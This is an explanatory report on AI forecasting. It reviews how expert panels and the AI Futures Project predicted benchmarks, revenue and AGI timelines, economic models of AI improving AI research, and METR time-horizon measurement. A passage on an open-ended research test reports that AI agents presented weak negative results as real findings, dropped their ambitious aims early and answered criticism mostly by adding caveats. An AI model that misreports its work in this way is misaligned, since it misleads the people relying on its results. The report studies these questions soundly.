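These forecasters expected fast progress and were mostly right about benchmarks. A few starting values were out of date, since OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to almost 72%. An outdated starting value also explains part of the error on revenue, but not most of it. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

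The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The second round, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people in industry and policy research, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared some of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is on the panel and checked his own forecasts as well.

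In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the same date, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panel members expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to be three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached three hours in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July.

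Todd looked at only some of the panel's questions, mostly ones about fast-moving measures, and not all of the forecasts he checked were too low. Most forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and he thinks they were right. His own forecasts for time horizons and the share of work done with AI may also prove accurate.

The FrontierMath forecasts are particularly useful because two groups predicted scores on the same test. The AI Digest's respondents almost exactly predicted the score for December 2025. With more than half a year of extra information, most of the expert panel expected a lower score even for December 2026. Todd's account of his own mistake may explain part of the difference. AI had progressed faster since 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.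 He also thought in percentage points. If a score doubles at a steady rate, it rises from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to rise from 2% to 4%, so someone who expects two more points each year will soon be far too low.

Forecasters made their largest misses on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated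 the proof, which may take years. If the proof fails, the original forecasts could still be reasonable, although Todd also counts hundreds of other open problems that AI had solved by October.

Forecasters were also divided over when AI would match them at forecasting. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Within about a year, the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is more cautious. It argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that news about such tests tends to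 leave out important qualifications, and that superforecasters working with AI will do best.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has published more detailed forecasts than almost anyone else, and has revised them in public. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* later described as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Their forecasts use several milestones that are easy to confuse:

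- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. It has to choose good research questions as well as write code.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters also call this AGI, short for artificial general intelligence.

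The scenario's date, 2027, was Kokotajlo's mode, or single most likely year, and was never the team's median forecast. His median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance, was 2028. The mode and median can be far apart. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the rest evenly over the next 30 years has a mode of 2027 and a median of about 2038. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and reported a much longer delay than the forecasters had announced. To correct this, co-author Eli Lifland set out his own and Kokotajlo's past views in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The table gives their median dates for AGI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

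| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The later dates at the end of 2025 came mainly from the project's revised model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario against its first year and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. At that pace, an event the scenario places 12 months after its publication would take 16 months.

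Progress was slower than predicted on some measures and faster on others, which the single percentage does not show. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench score would be 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its market value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The percentage also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

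The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The most important measure for a story about AI taking over AI research is how much AI speeds up research, and the forecasters put that at only 17% of what they had predicted. Part of the shortfall was an error about the starting point, because they had cut their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Todd makes the same point with later figures. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

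In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median dates for an automated coder earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements had led them to revise their estimate of how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, from every 5.5 months to every 4 or 4.5. If ten doublings remained, the change to 4 months would by itself move the date 15 months earlier. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one. This was a judgement about what the measurements meant, which he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement moves the date about another six months earlier.

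By August the team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI's help. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimates, in which the present uplift is 2, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. But estimates of the present uplift varied enough to move this date by 20 months. Anthropic's staff put the uplift at about 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low, and starting from 1.2 would delay the date to about May 2029.

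Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations of uplift, revenue and time horizon gave almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The team acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs to fit what they already believed. They also changed what they were forecasting. From August, their dates assumed that AI would progress as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so a small change between April and August can't be read simply as a change of mind about AI.

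On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced much larger changes. All six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The November headline concerns a harder milestone than April's automated coder, so comparing the two dates would understate how much the forecasts had changed.

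They gave most weight to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In even their fastest August forecast, the chance of this happening by November was below 4%. Three methods had agreed in August, but the forecast was evidently less secure than their agreement suggested. In November they again used several methods, and most of the dates for a superhuman researcher fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of those methods extend the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is again weaker support than it looks. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

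### Forecasts that were too early

Leaders of AI companies have generally been too optimistic, though by less than their critics expected. Todd estimates that events they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. Anthropic has made the unusually bold forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive by early 2027, which is now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under a fairly precise definition.

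Other forecasts were too early because people and governments responded more slowly than the technology changed. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was about a third of what the AI Digest's respondents expected. *AI 2027* forecast that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but its authors have seen no sign of that. They consider their forecast of public attention to AI their largest error, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it.

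In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts have also been far too optimistic about AI's ability to do practical work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI, he calculates that AI could handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Time horizons estimated from a capabilities index were 33 and 41 times as long, and *AI 2027* had predicted tasks more than a hundred times as long.

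Part of this gap comes from measuring different things. METR times skilled people who may not know the particular problem, while a company's own experts do the same work up to ten times faster. *AI 2027* also predicted a difference between benchmark tasks and real work. A constant gap would matter less than it seems, because a hundredfold difference is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent rate. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing, since the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His evidence covers only a few months at one company, and his 16-minute figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. If the slower growth continued, though, forecasters could keep underestimating test scores while expecting AI to do researchers' jobs sooner than it will.

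### Underestimation or overreaction?

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Judged by their later forecasts, both had been underestimating progress, although nobody yet knows whether the later forecasts are right.

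Since 2025 the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again, and other forecasters seem to have done the same. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, recalls that short timelines became popular across the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. By the end of that year, forecasts were later than they had been before those models appeared. Forecasters who read too much into each new result would produce reversals like these. The reversals could also be reasonable if the evidence was mixed, and the AI Futures Project had a specific reason for its later dates in late 2025, since it had found problems in its old model.

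The November revision is a harder case. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the number that moved the forecasts most was very uncertain. When a rough measurement gives a value that looked very unlikely beforehand, the best estimate usually lies between the old expectation and the measurement. One of Lifland and colleagues' calculations also used an estimate for May 2026, and it gave a later date than the calculation based on November alone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks many of them are making up for earlier reluctance to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting, and should have changed their minds months ago.

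Mowshowitz's two complaints are compatible, and the record supports both. Between 2021 and 2026 most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, mathematical research and revenue, plausibly because they expected fast trends to slow towards older ones. Forecasters who expect this will be surprised repeatedly, and may then make one large revision after a single striking report. The record is less useful for deciding whether to shorten long-range forecasts, because it covers a single period of rapid progress in which the same few advances produced many of the surprises. Forecasts for another period might err in the other direction.

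Experts also still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date was 2050, on a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Five months later, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds of a similar milestone by the end of 2027, provided that companies or governments don't slow development. Anyone will be able to score that forecast in 2028, but only if this condition holds.

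## What do models of AI improving AI predict?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier because AI appeared to be speeding up AI research. A speed-up that will reinforce itself can look the same at first as one that will fade, so a trend line cannot distinguish them. Researchers have therefore modelled the feedback loop directly. In the simplest models, the outcome depends on whether one number is above or below 1, and there is not enough data to tell which it is.

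Many people in the field expect an intelligence explosion once AI can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. All but two were willing to discuss, or at least speculate about, an explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at leading AI companies. The models give the sceptics some support, because in them automation leads to an explosion only if AI produces improvements faster than further improvements become harder to find.

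### The standard model

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Applied to AI, it tracks the efficiency of software, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700. The equation is

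dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. As software improves, A^β rises and growth slows, unless a company keeps adding researchers.

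If research effort grows steadily, software efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative research input. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Doubling cumulative research input makes software about 2.3 times as efficient if r is 1.2, and about 1.7 times as efficient if r is 0.8.

AI changes the model because software can now supply the labour. Suppose AI can do a researcher's whole job. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A even if the company buys no more chips. Replacing L with A in the growth rate gives

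growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β) = A^(β(r−1))

This is the power-law equation from long-run economic history, with e equal to β(r−1). If r is above 1, each improvement expands the research workforce by more than enough to offset the next idea being harder to find, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

This example uses β = 1, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). The unit of time in the table is the length of the first doubling.

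| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Infinity reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times as long | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The value of β affects how quickly growth speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. With r at 1.2 and β at 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling, compared with 7.7 times when β is 1.

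Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every eight months, and automation then makes research ten times as fast. At r = 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, but the first ten would still take only about 16 months in total, compared with almost seven years at the old pace. The value of r determines whether the acceleration sustains itself, but the size of the initial jump matters as much over the first two years.

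Ord points out that the model describes growth in the efficiency of AI, and therefore in the number of AI researchers, but holds each researcher's intelligence roughly constant. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do so whenever that helped more than improving efficiency. Nobody has yet produced a comparable model of growth in intelligence, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it.

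### How large is r?

When progress is steady, r equals the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples too. That gives an r of 1, which is the dividing line.

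Other reasonable inputs can make r much lower or much higher. The estimates Cunningham and colleagues collect for the largest models put efficiency growth between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. r is about 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold and effort grows 3.3-fold, and about 3.3 if efficiency grows tenfold and effort only doubles.

Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people, chips for running experiments and, increasingly, chips for running AI agents. A company's spending on each would show how much weight to give it, but companies do not publish the breakdown. Analysts who count only people will probably overestimate r. If headcount doubles each year while efficiency triples, r appears to be about 1.6. But the researchers also had far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to them came from the extra chips.

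In earlier studies, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) examined the history of software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both groups estimate that progress does not sustain an acceleration without further feedback, such as AI labour. Eth and Davidson concluded that adding AI labour would probably be enough, because efficiency seemed to have grown faster than the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also rely on historical data. The journalist Dong Jing reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that they cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research.

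These central estimates make an r above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but they come from a few fields and from research done almost entirely by people. The returns could also be changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match this increase in effort, r is lower than the older data suggest. However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns so far.

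### Why the length of a cycle matters

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain in efficiency immediately adds to the research workforce. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

Growth models that advance in fixed steps never reach infinity. Ord's theorem also covers steps of changing length. In his model, capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

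- Generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The improvements, added together over all those cycles, have no upper limit.

In a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed halves the time the AI needs for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, and speed grows without limit in that time, which is a singularity. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time would grow without limit and the singularity would never come. If every cycle of improvement took the same time, only finitely many would fit in before any given date, so there would be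 no singularity however large the gain from each cycle.

Growth can therefore be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will be about 67 times its starting level after ten months, but it will be finite at every later date. A forecaster could easily fit a hyperbola to the first three months and wrongly predict a date when the measure becomes infinite.

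Continuous equations can behave the same way. If dx/dt = x·log x, the growth rate rises exponentially, but x stays finite at every date. The standard model excludes this case by assuming a power law, in which all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord thinks growth without a singularity looks much more likely once a model accounts for generation times, because nobody could shorten every part of AI development towards zero.

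Some feedback loops are already short. It can take an AI agent seconds to rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives its model tools and instructions. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so those gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades.

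A minimum generation time would keep progress from becoming infinite, but progress could still be very fast. If Solomonoff's example had a minimum of one month, the first five doublings would still take just under four years. After that, computer speed would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects a process of this kind to pass through four stages: growth at roughly today's rate, an acceleration as cycles get shorter, a much faster but steady exponential, and a plateau at some limit on capability. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress each year.

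*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit using an equation with a built-in delay. Burtsev divides the boost an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from cycle to cycle. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many chips and people a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or raise the ratio.

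The ratio can't always be inferred from the pace of progress. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress even when the ratio is below 1, and a ratio just above 1 may take many cycles to produce a visible acceleration. A single company's ratio can also understate the industry's, because companies learn from each other. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration, even though each could accurately report that its own improvements were not.

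Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a singularity is coming, because the conditions for one depend on the whole course of the process. Slow growth now could still give way to much faster growth later. Measuring r above 1 this year would be only weak evidence for an explosion, unless there were also reasons to expect r to stay above 1.

Even a real singularity in a measurement might mean little. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, but its share of correct answers only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, according to Ord. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

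### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

The model holds computing power fixed, which simplifies the mathematics but may be its least realistic assumption. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released, and most of the rest for experiments. If every promising idea needs a large training run, a thousand times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other. If research labour and experiments are strong complements, the feedback weakens as AI labour becomes abundant, even if r was above 1 at the start.

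A good researcher can sometimes make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them carefully or learning more from each one. Better software also reduces the computing power some experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale and the full scale keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether researchers have to test at that scale. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe that attempt as inconclusive. A proper test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive.

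For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. They would give up a larger share of staff than of computing power, which fits the idea that computing power is already the scarcer input. But this evidence is indirect, and we can infer little from it about what would happen with a thousand times as much AI labour.

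There is also a second argument about chips. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress in algorithms helped large models far more than small ones. An extreme version of this pattern is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two quantities. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips. Automated researchers could then discover brilliant methods that no existing data centre could exploit, and capability would stop at T².

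Cunningham and colleagues reply that the pattern may reflect the period in which it arose. The computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers who expected far more chips next year had good reason to look for methods that worked well at larger scale, and little reason to look for ways to use a fixed number of chips better. If the number of chips stopped growing, that incentive would shift, and researchers might find useful methods that nobody had looked for. This reply is plausible but untested, because the number of chips has kept growing throughout the period.

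Computing power would also grow, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. This economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so on its own. It is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips might therefore limit an explosion that takes months but do less to prevent one that takes years.

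### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities, which lets them avoid specifying how people, chips and AI agents combine. The first is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and the second is how much capability increases when software becomes more efficient. If the product of all three is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

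The last of these quantities is the easiest to estimate. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep progress from slowing down, which means effort must rise by about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with an actual rise of about 9%.

The 9% comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

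Their conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on r. If r were 1.2, the threshold would fall to about 13%. At 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, it would fall to about 8%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because research also needs chips, total research effort rises by less than engineers' own speed-up. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point, well below even the 8% threshold.

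Differences in these inputs may explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he accepts that he could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' main figures imply that it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger, and the gains in METR's survey would imply roughly 3.5 to seven times.

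An average over 16 points can also hide the recent rise that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Improvements in AI that only completes a few lines of code add little to research, but a small improvement may matter a great deal once AI can run a whole experiment. The calculation is good evidence that the loop did not sustain itself on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

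### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

According to Dong, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that AI has fully automated AI research and that returns stay similar to those in the historical data. It does not include a date for full automation.

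Most of the extra research would come from running many copies of the AI. A leading company employs a few thousand researchers. If AI matched the best of them and cost about as much to run as today's leading models, Chan and colleagues estimate that the company's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least several million researchers. Each update to the underlying model would also improve every copy at once.

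The simple model above gives a rough check on the timing. If efficiency is initially tripling each year and β equals 1, then at r = 1.9 progress becomes ten times faster after about 11 months, by which time efficiency has risen about 13-fold. At r = 1.2, the same speedup takes more than four years and a 100,000-fold rise in efficiency. A large jump at the moment of automation would shorten both times. The historical data are not precise enough to distinguish these two values of r, yet the higher one requires only a fairly modest improvement in software, while the lower one requires an improvement so large that it might run into physical or practical limits first.

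The paper acknowledges that the explosion might stop or fail to start for several reasons. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists limits on hardware, work that is hard to automate fully and diminishing returns to research. Chan and colleagues argue that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. Such tasks are a particular problem for a tenfold estimate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, and every project needed that tenth, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly.

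### Can AI agents answer a research question?

In July 2026 a Princeton-led group published a test of how much AI research AI can do. Developers usually test AI on research tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small model train faster. Agents have beaten human experts on several of these tasks, but much research has no such score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is poor evidence of quality. When NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

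In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to share their research questions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments and full web access. It could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

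They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model credit unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

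The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so bias could have affected the scores. But bias is unlikely to explain both rejections, because the agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and those reviewers never recommended acceptance either. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

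Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. The result is mainly evidence that mid-2026 systems could not run AI research by themselves. It is weaker evidence against a substantial speed-up in research, since researchers who no longer have to do the engineering can try more ideas.

Uneven abilities of this kind could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would cut the total computing power needed by almost half, but little more could be saved until someone improved the other process. During the spurt, growth figures could look like the beginning of an explosion. Agents are most likely to cause a spurt in work that a computer can check easily, such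 as making code run faster, and least likely to cause one in choosing what to investigate.

The standard model represents all research work with one variable, L, but OpenAI's measurements show that its agents are improving quickly and are much better at some kinds of work than others. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research. If these rates keep rising, engineering will soon stop limiting research, and the pace will depend more on judgement about which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach.

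## Can tests of AI keep up with AI?

To tell whether AI is speeding up AI research, forecasters have to measure how capable each new system is. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure, and several forecasts of fast progress rely on it. But in May 2026 the strongest model reached the top of the range that METR could measure, and METR did not publish results from harder tasks until November.

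### Timing people to measure machines

Most benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody had made one test with questions easy enough for GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to solve this problem. It put three sets of tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people to complete.

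METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

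p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam gives about four hours for its 80% horizon. If the 50% figure were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1, and the model would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

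A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again after a failure would therefore often not help.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's researchers scored them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results have almost no bearing on whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased.

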